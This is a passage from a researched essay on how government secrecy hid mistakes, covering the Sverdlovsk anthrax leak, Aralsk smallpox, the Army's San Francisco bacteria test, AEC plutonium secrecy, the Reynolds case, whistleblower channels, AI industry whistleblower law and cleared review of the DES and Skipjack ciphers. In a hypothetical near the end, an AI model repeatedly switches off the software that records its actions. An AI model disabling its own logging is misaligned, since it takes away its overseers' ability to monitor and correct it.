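There is only weak evidence for Alibek's further claim that the cover-up spread the disease because city workers stirred up the spores again when they hosed down roofs and roads. Meselson and colleagues thought that spores stirred up this way caused few if any of the inhaled infections, and that a single exposure with a long incubation period explained the later deaths. The charge that the authorities lost nine days is better supported.

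### How the program learned

In 1984 Chernyshov came to work at Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan that Alibek was running as a replacement for Sverdlovsk. Nobody had told Alibek about Chernyshov's part in the accident at Sverdlovsk, and he learned of it only when a colleague teased Chernyshov in front of him. Chernyshov had never been punished. Alibek believed a thorough investigation would have raised too many awkward questions, even inside the Soviet government.

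Another veteran of Compound 19 told Alibek about a second accident there, within a year or so of the first. A container of dried anthrax fell open when the cart carrying it hit a bump. The officer in charge closed it, had the area disinfected and did not tell his superiors. Nobody fell ill. A plant can learn from near misses like this without anyone being harmed, if its managers hear about them.

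News of the 1979 leak spread by gossip. Within a year every senior official in Biopreparat knew that something terrible had happened, and Alibek says he applied some of the lessons at his own plants. But gossip conveys technical details poorly, and official accounts still repeated the cover story. In the late 1980s General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the army's biological weapons directorate, asked Alibek to approve a paper blaming contaminated meat. When Alibek, by then one of the most senior people in the program, asked him for the real cause, Lebedinsky replied that it was contaminated meat and that he would give the same answer every time.

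The leadership made one large change in 1981, when it ordered anthrax production to move from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, in a remote part of Kazakhstan, which presumably put fewer civilians at risk. Alibek says it did this because Western governments were by then watching Sverdlovsk. If he is right, the leak of information abroad influenced the decision more than the deaths did.

### Why the meat story lasted

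In October 1979, a Russian émigré publication in West Germany reported a germ accident. According to *Accident at Compound 19* (Durant, 2020), the United States asked Moscow for an explanation five times between March 1980 and October 1981, and raised the matter four more times by 1989. Soviet officials refused every request, saying the treaty did not cover the outbreak.

American officials were right about the source but wrong about much else. Their account included an explosion and up to 2,000 deaths. Because people kept dying for weeks, intelligence analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. Some analysts also suspected that Soviet scientists had engineered a deadlier germ. Geneticists did not disprove that until 2016, when they used tissue from two victims.

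The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical of the leak theory, partly because the intelligence reports were mostly second-hand and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual (Wampler and Blanton, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, 2001).

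Meselson was also puzzled that cases kept appearing for weeks. Doctors thought anthrax took only a few days to develop, so a single cloud of spores could not easily explain someone falling ill six weeks later. Contaminated meat could, he later said in Frontline's *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, because people might keep it in the refrigerator for weeks. Animal experiments in the 1950s had already shown that inhaled spores could take weeks to cause disease, but the participants in the dispute had overlooked them. The mistake came from that oversight, and Soviet secrecy made it harder to discover.

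In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States. They described 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form, and showed autopsy material. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of the disease, and the following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He has since pointed out that he never denied the Soviet Union had a weapons program and that he kept pressing Moscow to let in independent scientists.

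Alibek had read the Soviet paper before the doctors left Moscow and thought no competent epidemiologist would believe it. He wondered why people would keep eating suspect meat for weeks, and why most of the victims were adult men. He refused to endorse the paper, but no one outside Moscow heard his objections. He was astonished to learn that the tour had succeeded.

The argument may have given the program extra years. Meselson thinks the West lost ground because the Soviet Union kept building very large facilities. Alibek says in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, an interview under his original name, that severe pressure in 1979 would have closed the program by the mid-1980s, but this is a guess. American intelligence agencies never accepted the meat story, so it is unclear how much pressure a united scientific opinion would have added.

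### What the map showed

Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. He gave no details. Meselson and his colleagues reached the city the next month and returned in 1993.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. Durant reports that in December 1990, after Soviet newspapers began to question the official story, the government ordered the destruction of all documents about the outbreak. The team instead used a list of 68 dead, compiled from KGB records so that the state could compensate their families. It also read names on gravestones and interviewed survivors and the relatives of 43 of the dead. Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, along with tissue samples.

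The team used these sources to identify 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. It knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Three of the remaining six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there.

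Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve training at an army base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, as one man's diary confirmed, and the men went home each evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day, no earlier than that Monday. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April but very rarely during the rest of the month. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

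The team had to judge whether to place each person at work or at home, and it probably missed many survivors. Neither problem could have affected the wind or the sheep in the villages. The results also count against Alibek's date of Friday 30 March, when the reservists had not yet arrived. He suspected the KGB of changing the dates in medical files, but the KGB probably could not also have changed a private diary and an American weather archive.

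Meselson and colleagues could not determine what had caused the release because they had no access to Compound 19. Russian officials later denied the release again. Wampler and Blanton quote a general who said in 1998 that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the compensation list includes five people who lived there.

### Smallpox at Aralsk

The army may have had an earlier warning that its secret biological work could kill civilians. Between August and October 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, then a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The three who died, a young woman and two babies, were unvaccinated. The Soviet Union had eliminated endemic smallpox in 1936. Officials kept the outbreak secret, although an international agreement required them to report it to the World Health Organization. The outside world got the full medical report only in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas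 published a translation in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*.

The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist who had just returned from a research voyage near Vozrozhdeniye Island, the army's main testing ground for biological weapons. The official report concluded that she had caught the disease ashore at one of the ports. When Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia, called her in 2002, she told him she had never left the ship. He concluded she had probably breathed in virus from a weapons test.

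Several experts commented on his analysis for Tucker and Zilinskas. Peter Jahrling, a US Army virologist, found it convincing, as did Serguei Popov, who had worked at Biopreparat and said the army had tested a smallpox weapon on the island in the early 1970s. Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist, pointed out that the official report contradicts itself about dates and mentions a friend on the ship who fell ill a day earlier. The report omits the result of the friend's blood test.

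D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, called the analysis "regrettably flawed". He objected mainly to Zelicoff's suggestion that the strain was unusually dangerous and could overcome the vaccine, which ten cases were far too few to support. He accepted that a test might have caused the outbreak.

Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy health minister, said much the same in a Moscow newspaper in 2001. The Los Angeles Times (2002) quotes him as saying he had telephoned Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, about smallpox from the island. His account is open to doubt because he had also led the delegation that gave Americans the contaminated meat explanation. A weapons test remains the most likely explanation, but nobody has produced the island's records for that summer, which could settle the matter.

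Soviet doctors took about six weeks to recognise the disease as smallpox. Secrecy may not explain the delay, even though nobody had told them what the army was doing on the island. When a pilgrim brought smallpox into Yugoslavia from Iraq in 1972, doctors there also needed about six weeks, and 35 people died. Few physicians in either country would have expected a disease that had been absent for so long. Once the Soviet authorities knew it was smallpox, they vaccinated nearly 50,000 people within two weeks, isolated hundreds and stopped almost all traffic in and out of the town.

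If a test caused the outbreak, the army knew by the end of 1971 that its work could infect people who knew nothing about it, and that their doctors would be slow to recognise the disease. Eight years later, the army again left local doctors to work out the cause of an outbreak themselves.

### Did secrecy slow the weapons down?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who has interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that secrecy also damaged the weapons work itself. Much laboratory knowledge is unwritten practical skill, which people learn by working beside someone who has it and by hearing which attempts failed and why. Covert programs scatter their staff among hidden sites and forbid them to talk, so each group tends to repeat mistakes that another group has made. She finds this pattern in both the Soviet and the Iraqi programs.

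The move from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk fits her argument. Written instructions were evidently not enough, because the army also transferred 65 of its technicians and scientists, beginning in 1983. Even with their help, Alibek's team did not successfully test its new weapon until 1987. When Alibek took over at Stepnogorsk, he could read only the parts of the governing decree that concerned his own duties, while a KGB officer stood behind him.

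The Soviet program nevertheless became enormous. By the late 1980s it employed about 60,000 people, and Biopreparat alone had some 40 facilities. Alibek claims that the country stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and that Biopreparat was developing a new weapon every year. He had reason to make his old organisation sound formidable, but American officials who visited Stepnogorsk in 1995 saw the scale of the plant there. Compartmentalisation did not stop a rich state willing to spend for decades from building a large program. It may have made each result slower and more expensive, but nobody can measure by how much because the program can't be rerun without the secrecy.

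Iraq's program made much less progress. By the 1991 Gulf War it had produced biological agents, but its weapons were crude. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory predicts this result, but either Iraq's shortage of experienced specialists or its few years of serious work could also explain it. The American program, which President Richard Nixon ended in 1969, may be a more helpful comparison. Durant cites the historian Seth Carus's judgement that it was the most accomplished of the Cold War, although it employed far fewer people than the Soviet one. The American program was also secret, so the comparison suggests at most that how a program shares knowledge internally matters as well as its size.

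Secrecy rules that slow work on biological weapons, a result opponents of the weapons can welcome, also slow improvements in safety. A technician who may not discuss a failed batch with another plant also cannot ask how that plant keeps track of its filters. Residents near a secret laboratory may therefore face more danger from accidents even as work on the weapon slows.

### Bacteria over San Francisco

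An untested assumption also caused trouble in the American program. In September 1950 a Navy vessel released bacteria off San Francisco, without the residents' consent, to find out how vulnerable a coastal city would be to a biological attack. The Army had chosen species it believed to be harmless, including *Serratia marcescens*, whose bright red colonies are easy to recognise.

Within weeks, doctors at Stanford University's hospital, then in San Francisco, began to see *Serratia* infections, which they had never seen there before. They eventually counted eleven patients, one of whom, Edward Nevin, was recovering from prostate surgery and died when the infection reached his heart. The doctors thought the cases unusual enough to describe in a medical journal in 1951, but they didn't know about the test.

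The Army did hear about the infections. According to *Clouds of Secrecy* (1988), by the political scientist Leonard Cole, it consulted a small group of outside experts in confidence. They advised that *Serratia* caused illness so rarely that the tests could continue, even over populated areas. These cleared reviewers shared a view common among microbiologists at the time. But they were judging a risk to people who did not know they were exposed, and physicians who treated frail patients could not challenge the advice because they never saw it.

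Newspapers revealed the San Francisco test in 1976, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings the next year. The Army acknowledged 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969, and said that 80 of them had used live bacteria its researchers then considered harmless. The rest had used chemicals or other substitutes. An official from the Centers for Disease Control told the senators that any microbe can cause harm if a vulnerable person is exposed to enough of it. By then doctors knew that *Serratia* caused serious infections in hospital patients. The hearings allowed people outside the program to dispute the assumption that the bacteria were harmless, eight years after the tests had ended.

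It is still uncertain whether the test killed Nevin. The timing is suspicious, but all eleven patients were in one hospital and had undergone medical procedures, which suggests that the infection could have spread there independently of the Navy's test. The Centers for Disease Control found the Army's strain in none of the 100 *Serratia* outbreaks it later reviewed. The best time to compare the hospital's bacteria with the Army's was the autumn of 1950, when the doctors had fresh samples, but they did not know about the test.

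## Can insiders, courts or legislators expose a mistake that is classified?

Congress did not question the Army in public about the bacteria test off San Francisco until 27 years later. American law offers quicker ways to expose a mistake. An employee with a security clearance can complain to an inspector general or to certain committees of Congress, a judge can order the government to produce a document, and a legislator can demand answers. But each of these depends on officials who decide what is secret, and some have used that power to hide mistakes.

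### Secrets kept from juries

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. Nobody expected the patients to benefit. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, one of the project's senior doctors, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it contained nothing that the rules protected. The AEC took over the project in January 1947 and kept the report secret.

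The AEC's reasons came out after President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to search the government's files. *The AEC's Reaction*, part of ACHRE's 1995 report, quotes an AEC declassification officer who feared that the experiments had left the government open to "a devastating lawsuit". In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this worry into a general instruction. According to Deseret News, he told staff to release nothing about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such papers as secret.

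That September the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed classifying as Confidential any document with information about known medical or public health hazards. Insurance and public relations officials checked medical papers before release until at least 1949. The insurance staff noted that one paper might arouse "claim consciousness" among former employees, though they saw no strong reason to block it. According to Deseret News, officials also tried to keep secret a study showing that the radiation standards for government employees had been too low, because they feared for the employees' morale.

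The AEC also misused a good rule for protecting patients. In 1947 its general manager required that patients in experiments give informed consent and have some prospect of benefit. The AEC would declassify only earlier experiments that had met these conditions. None of the 17 plutonium injections carried out before the rule had met them, so the experiments most open to criticism stayed secret. A full 1950 report on the injections became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

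ACHRE found that the AEC had publicly promised to limit secrecy to national security while privately weighing its image and legal liability. The committee also acknowledged that the government very rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects after about 1950, and that some of the secrecy it did impose was justified. Some officials may also have sincerely believed that anything that turned the public against the nuclear program endangered the country, a belief that would let them classify embarrassing documents without feeling dishonest.

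Presidents have limited classification to national security since 1951, but ACHRE found that officials were still citing public relations as a reason to withhold details of the injections in the early 1970s. The 1947 papers are unusually good evidence because their writers stated their motives plainly. Officials who know the rules forbid such motives are less likely to write them down, so nobody can say how common the practice has been since.

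### The crash report that no judge read

On 6 October 1948 an engine caught fire on an Air Force B-29 bomber over Waycross, Georgia. The aircraft was testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died in the crash. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The government refused, first citing an old law about the custody of official records and later adding that the aircraft had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered it to show the report to him alone so he could decide whether it contained any secrets. Fisher (2007), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, describes other federal judges who had recently handled such disputes this way, including one who read a Navy crash report and found no military secret in it. When the government still refused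 to show Kirkpatrick the report, he treated the widows' claim of negligence as established and awarded them $225,000. An appeals court agreed.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three. The majority saw a "reasonable danger" that the report would mention the secret equipment, and thought the widows should first have accepted the government's offer to let them question the three surviving crew members. None of the justices had read the report. The ruling formally established the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court on national security grounds. The widows then settled for $170,000.

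Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash. In February 2000 she searched the internet for the accident and found a hobbyist who sold declassified crash reports. She expected the report to contain military secrets, but it mentioned only in passing that the aircraft carried secret equipment, which newspapers had reported the day after the crash.

The report did contain evidence of negligence. According to Fisher, the Air Force had not installed heat shields on the engines, and nobody had briefed the civilians on using parachutes or getting out in an emergency. The encyclopedia article *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft was "not considered safe for flight" because the Air Force had not complied with two of its own technical orders. When the widows' lawyers asked whether the government had prescribed any changes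 to stop the engines overheating, it answered no.

### Did the government deceive the courts?

The families went back to court in 2003, accusing the government of fraud, and lost. Much of the argument concerned the word "its". The Air Force Secretary had sworn that the aircraft carried confidential equipment and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would do harm. The families read this as a claim that the report described the equipment, which it did not.

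The appeals court's opinion in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005) held that "its" more naturally meant the aircraft. A report on an engine fire did discuss how the aircraft worked, and the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s. Because the statement could be true, it was not perjury, and the fraud claim failed. Aldisert added that nobody could now tell which trivial detail might have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

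In its Supreme Court brief in *Herring v. United States*, the Justice Department pointed to such details. The crash report revealed that the secret project needed an aircraft able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher, and described how the Air Force wanted mechanics to fix the engines. The department also denied the families' charge that officials had engineered a test case to win a new privilege, on the grounds that the government's main argument in 1953 had been different.

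Fisher answers that a judge who reads a document in private discloses nothing, which seems right. Kirkpatrick could have crossed out the altitude and given the widows the passage about the heat shields. *The Los Angeles Times Mistakenly Traces the History of State Secrets*, on the History News Network, makes the related point that the privilege is older than the case and that the real error was that the judges were willing to trust untested claims.

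The Air Force also defended secrecy on safety grounds. Its chief lawyer swore that keeping witness statements confidential encouraged "uninhibited admissions" in later accident inquiries. The Supreme Court accepted a privilege of this sort in 1984. The need for frankness is a good reason to keep a mechanic's confession from opposing lawyers, but it does not justify giving them a false answer about the engines.

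Secrecy prevented a public finding of negligence, which might have given commanders a stronger reason to enforce the orders that Air Force mechanics had failed to follow. It did not hide the fault from the people who could fix it, because the Air Force had already issued those orders.

Later administrations used the precedent in cases with much higher stakes. The CIA seized and secretly imprisoned Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, after confusing him with someone else. He sued, but a court dismissed the case in 2006 after the government invoked the privilege. The CIA's own inspector general was able to investigate what the court had declined to examine, and concluded in 2007 that the agency had lacked sufficient grounds to seize him, but El-Masri got nothing from that finding.

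### The Moynihan Commission

The Air Force declassified the B-29 report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953*. By then the government held more than 1.5 billion classified pages over 25 years old. That figure comes from the *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) of the Moynihan Commission, which Congress created to study government secrecy.

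The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know. About three million people in government and industry could classify information, and it found that accountability for doing so "barely exists". Officials risked punishment for classifying too little but faced little risk for classifying too much. The commission did not want to abolish secrecy, but it argued that when the government classifies too much, people take real secrets less seriously and officials leak whatever helps their side of an argument.

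It also recalled that in 1970 a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz had found that classifying technical information might do more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review". That finding is more credible because it came from the Defense Department's own advisers.

The commission's main proposal was a law to replace the system of presidential orders. Officials would have to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything, and most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them. The law would also state that it gave no authority to withhold information from Congress. Blanton (2016) told legislators in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious* that the government had never carried out most of the recommendations. One exception is a national declassification centre,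 which the Obama administration created by executive order in 2009.

Overclassification makes errors harder to expose because the same restrictions apply to every classified page. An employee who wants to show an outsider a harmless, carelessly classified document faces the same obstacles as one who wants to reveal a warhead design.

### How a cleared employee can complain

Most federal employees have had whistleblower protection since 1989, under a law that left out the intelligence agencies. Congress gave those agencies' staff and contractors a separate procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. DeVine (2024) describes this procedure in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a report for Congress.

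The employee starts with the agency's inspector general, an official who works inside the agency but investigates wrongdoing and waste independently of the people running its programs. To reach Congress this way, the complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which can be a serious problem, abuse or breach of the law in an intelligence activity, a lie to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting any of these. A difference of opinion about public policy does not qualify.

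The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and, if it is, to send it to the agency head. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and may add comments. A complaint about the agency head goes through the Director of National Intelligence or the Defense Secretary instead.

If an inspector general rejects the complaint or describes it inaccurately, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow the head's instructions on protecting classified material. No court can review how the agency handles any of these steps.

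In August 2019, an intelligence officer used this procedure to complain about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, decided that it was not an urgent concern and did not send it to the committees by the deadline. The committees learned of the complaint from the inspector general, and the dispute led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority to decide what is urgent. But a president can still dismiss them, as Trump did in April 2020 with the one who had handled this complaint.

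Despite its name, the 1998 law contained no protection against reprisals. President Barack Obama added specific protection in 2012 by signing Presidential Policy Directive 19, which Congress largely wrote into law two years later. The directive forbids agencies to punish intelligence employees for a lawful disclosure, or to take away an employee's or contractor's clearance for one. *Making Lawful Disclosures*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that the agency's inspector general must review a claim of reprisal. An employee who is still dissatisfied can then request an outside review from the inspector general for the whole intelligence community.

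In a legal analysis written for Congress, Perry explains that outside reviewers who find improper retaliation can only recommend that the agency head correct it. The agency head, who may be responsible for the retaliation, makes the final decision. The agency also has a defence if it can show that it would probably have taken the same action without the disclosure.

Employees, contractors and members of the armed forces have different protections, so two engineers on the same secret project may have different rights if one works for the government and the other for a contractor. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* also excludes the FBI, which has its own system.

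### Why losing a clearance is different from losing a job

Because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a person who loses a security clearance generally cannot ask an independent body to decide whether there was a good reason for it, although a fired employee can usually get that kind of review of a dismissal.

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, then removed him from his job, which required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper steps and whether the job really needed a clearance, but not whether the Navy was right to refuse him one. The Court reasoned that predicting who might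 betray a secret takes experience that outsiders lack, and that nobody has a right to a clearance.

Egan's case has mattered a great deal to whistleblowers, although he was not one himself. In 2000 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a State Department employee who said the department had suspended his clearance because he had reported wrongdoing. The board could not consider whether that was the reason. A manager who wants to punish a critic therefore has an incentive to question the critic's reliability instead of their work.

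The *Egan* opinion said that courts stay out of such decisions unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. In 2014 Congress prohibited the use of clearances for reprisals, but it left enforcement inside the executive branch.

### Do the official channels work?

Public figures on outcomes are scarce. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found in favour of the whistleblower once, in a case that took 742 days. This is hard to interpret because some people who file such complaints have performed badly or misunderstood the rules, and nobody knows how many of the 190 deserved to win. But an employee deciding whether to speak would probably find one success in 190 discouraging. The figures cover only reprisals, so they do not measure how often a report led an agency to fix the original problem.

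There is a serious case for strict channels. Someone who leaks a document may not know what else it reveals, just as a judge may not see why a bomber's altitude matters. The Moynihan Commission, though critical of secrecy, noted that exposing intelligence sources can lead to deaths. DeVine adds that employees who trust the official process are more likely to use it, which protects secrets as well as correcting mistakes. By the same logic, a channel that rarely protects the people who use it will encourage leaks.

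Congressional committees can respond to a complaint by holding closed hearings, demanding documents and cutting off money, but telling the public is harder. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, which allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a hearing in 1971. Senate rules also let the full Senate vote to publish classified information over the president's objection. But committees prefer to negotiate with the agencies, as the Senate intelligence committee did for months before it published a summary of its findings on the CIA's secret prisons in 2014.

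Sometimes legislators know about a problem but cannot explain it to anyone who might help. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of a surveillance law, but they could not say what it was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked documents about the mass collection of Americans' telephone records. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the program. Snowden also disclosed much about foreign intelligence that was unrelated to that program, so people who think disclosures should go only through official channels can cite his case too.

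### AI company staff

AI companies mostly protect their secrets by contract. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement may be fired or sued, but does not normally risk prison for describing a safety problem. Contracts can still be very effective at keeping people quiet. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

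The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mainly cover illegal conduct and many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. No intelligence agency permits its staff to go public in that situation.

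California's governor then commissioned a study from a group of academics. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to reduce it, alongside outside testing and public reporting. They reasoned that insiders and testers can reveal what a company's own disclosures leave out.

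California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". This is roughly a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The biggest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

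SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Its provisions do not cover a product engineer who happens to find a dangerous result, although other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. The need-to-know rule has the same weakness because it also depends on a person's assigned task.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. As introduced, it would cover employees, former employees and contractors of AI companies, whatever their role. They could report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, even if no law had been broken. They could make the report to Congress. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide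 within 180 days, take the case to a jury.

### One failed test under two sets of rules

Suppose an engineer tests an AI model that her employer plans to use for its own research. The model repeatedly switches off the software that records its actions. Her manager labels the result inconclusive and approves the model for use. The engineer's job is to assess such risks, so SB 53 can protect her if she works for a large developer in California. The table compares her position there with the one she would have on a classified project at an intelligence agency.

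| Whom she might tell | At the private company | On the classified project |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague on another team | Usually allowed, within the company's access rules | Only if the colleague has the right clearance and a need to know |
| Her manager's superior | Allowed; SB 53 protects her if the danger is serious enough | Allowed; federal rules prohibit reprisals |
| An official watchdog | The state attorney general or a federal authority | The agency's inspector general |
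| Congress | Allowed if her contract permits; the federal bill would protect her | The intelligence committees, normally through the inspector general |
| Her own lawyer | Allowed in confidence | Classified details only if the lawyer has permission to see them |
| A university expert | Probably a breach of contract | Probably a crime, unless the government gives the expert access |
| A journalist | She risks her job and a lawsuit | She risks her job, her clearance and prison |

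The classified project has one advantage, an inspector general who has the legal power to see its files, does not report to the manager who approved the model, and must decide within two weeks whether the complaint is credible. A complaint made through the company's anonymous channel may go to the executives who want the model in use. A state attorney general may have no specialist who understands the test, and might have to fight the company's lawyers for the data.

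The engineer on the classified project may still struggle to fit her concern into the legal definition. Her manager can say they simply disagree about how to interpret a test. The intelligence rules do not protect people who raise policy disputes or disagreements with management, and a technical dispute can look a lot like one. Roy Woodruff's grievance over the X-ray laser ended with the university's investigator attributing it to a difference of opinion. Even if the inspector general accepts her complaint at once, it may take three weeks to reach the committees, and the agency can use the model in the meantime.

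She may also be wrong. A fault in the test, rather than the model, may have switched off the recording software. At the company, she can ask an engineer on another team to rerun the test, and may know within a day. On the classified project, the engineer best able to check may lack access to the model, and she would have to persuade a security officer to grant it. The formal channels are meant for people confident enough to accuse somebody, so they are of little use to an engineer who wants a second opinion on an odd result.

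## Can a small group of cleared reviewers find what open review would find?

A secret program can clear a few outside experts to look for its mistakes. Cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, is the easiest field in which to test whether they would find as much as the wider scientific community. Secret and public experts have studied some of the same designs, and the dates of their work show who found each flaw first.

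### The attack that DES could resist

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. IBM designed a cipher with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The government adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design.

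DES encrypts 64 bits (zeros and ones) at a time with a 56-bit key. In each of 16 rounds, it combines key bits with message bits and feeds the results into eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The cipher's strength depends on these tables, because the other steps are simple enough to undo with algebra.

Differential cryptanalysis is one way to attack such a cipher. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages with a known difference and follows that difference through the rounds. The machine adds the same key bits to both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. If a table often turns one input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can guess the difference's path through the whole cipher and work back to the key.

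The designers ensured that no input difference to a table would produce the same output difference more than eight times in 32, or one time in four. They also arranged the connections so that a difference would spread to at least 1.6 tables per round on average, or about 19 tables over the 12 rounds that an attacker has to predict. If the tables act independently, the attacker's prediction is right at most about once in 360 billion attempts.

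Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's team had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Outsiders worked it out between about 1988 and 1990. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed it furthest, estimated that breaking DES this way would require about 160 trillion chosen messages. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they acknowledge that IBM discovered the attack first. Coppersmith helped design DES's tables and admits to strong opinions about them, but the tables are public, so anyone can check how well they resist the attack.

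IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Many people suspected that the silence hid a deliberate weakness. Other designers did not know to defend against the attack. The Japanese company NTT published the cipher FEAL in the 1980s, and outsiders broke versions of it with the same kind of attack. The NSA may have seen this as a benefit, since it wanted to read foreign messages.

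Critics working in the open still found problems with DES. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that its 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days by trying one after another. Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published another kind of attack in 1993. It needed fewer messages than Biham and Shamir's, and the tables resisted it less well.

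### The Clipper panel

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The chip used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. To reassure the public, the government invited eleven outside experts to get clearances, study the cipher and report their findings. Five accepted, including one who worked at the government's Sandia laboratories and one who worked at AT&T, which was making a telephone device that used the chip.

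*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break the Skipjack cipher by a shortcut. The panel first met on 21 June and reported on 28 July. It acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of work, so it concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack. The NSA had assigned dozens of people to attack the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The panel also ran its own tests on an NSA computer, with help from NSA staff.

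Open reviewers could examine Skipjack once the NSA declassified it on 24 June 1998. In *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) date their first notes to the next day. Within about a week they could break a version that lacked just three of the cipher's 320 simplest operations, and an ordinary computer could do it in seconds. But the best attack in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) covers only 31 of the 32 rounds and is only slightly faster than trying every key. The panel had been right about the cipher, though the cipher's safety margin against later attacks was thin.

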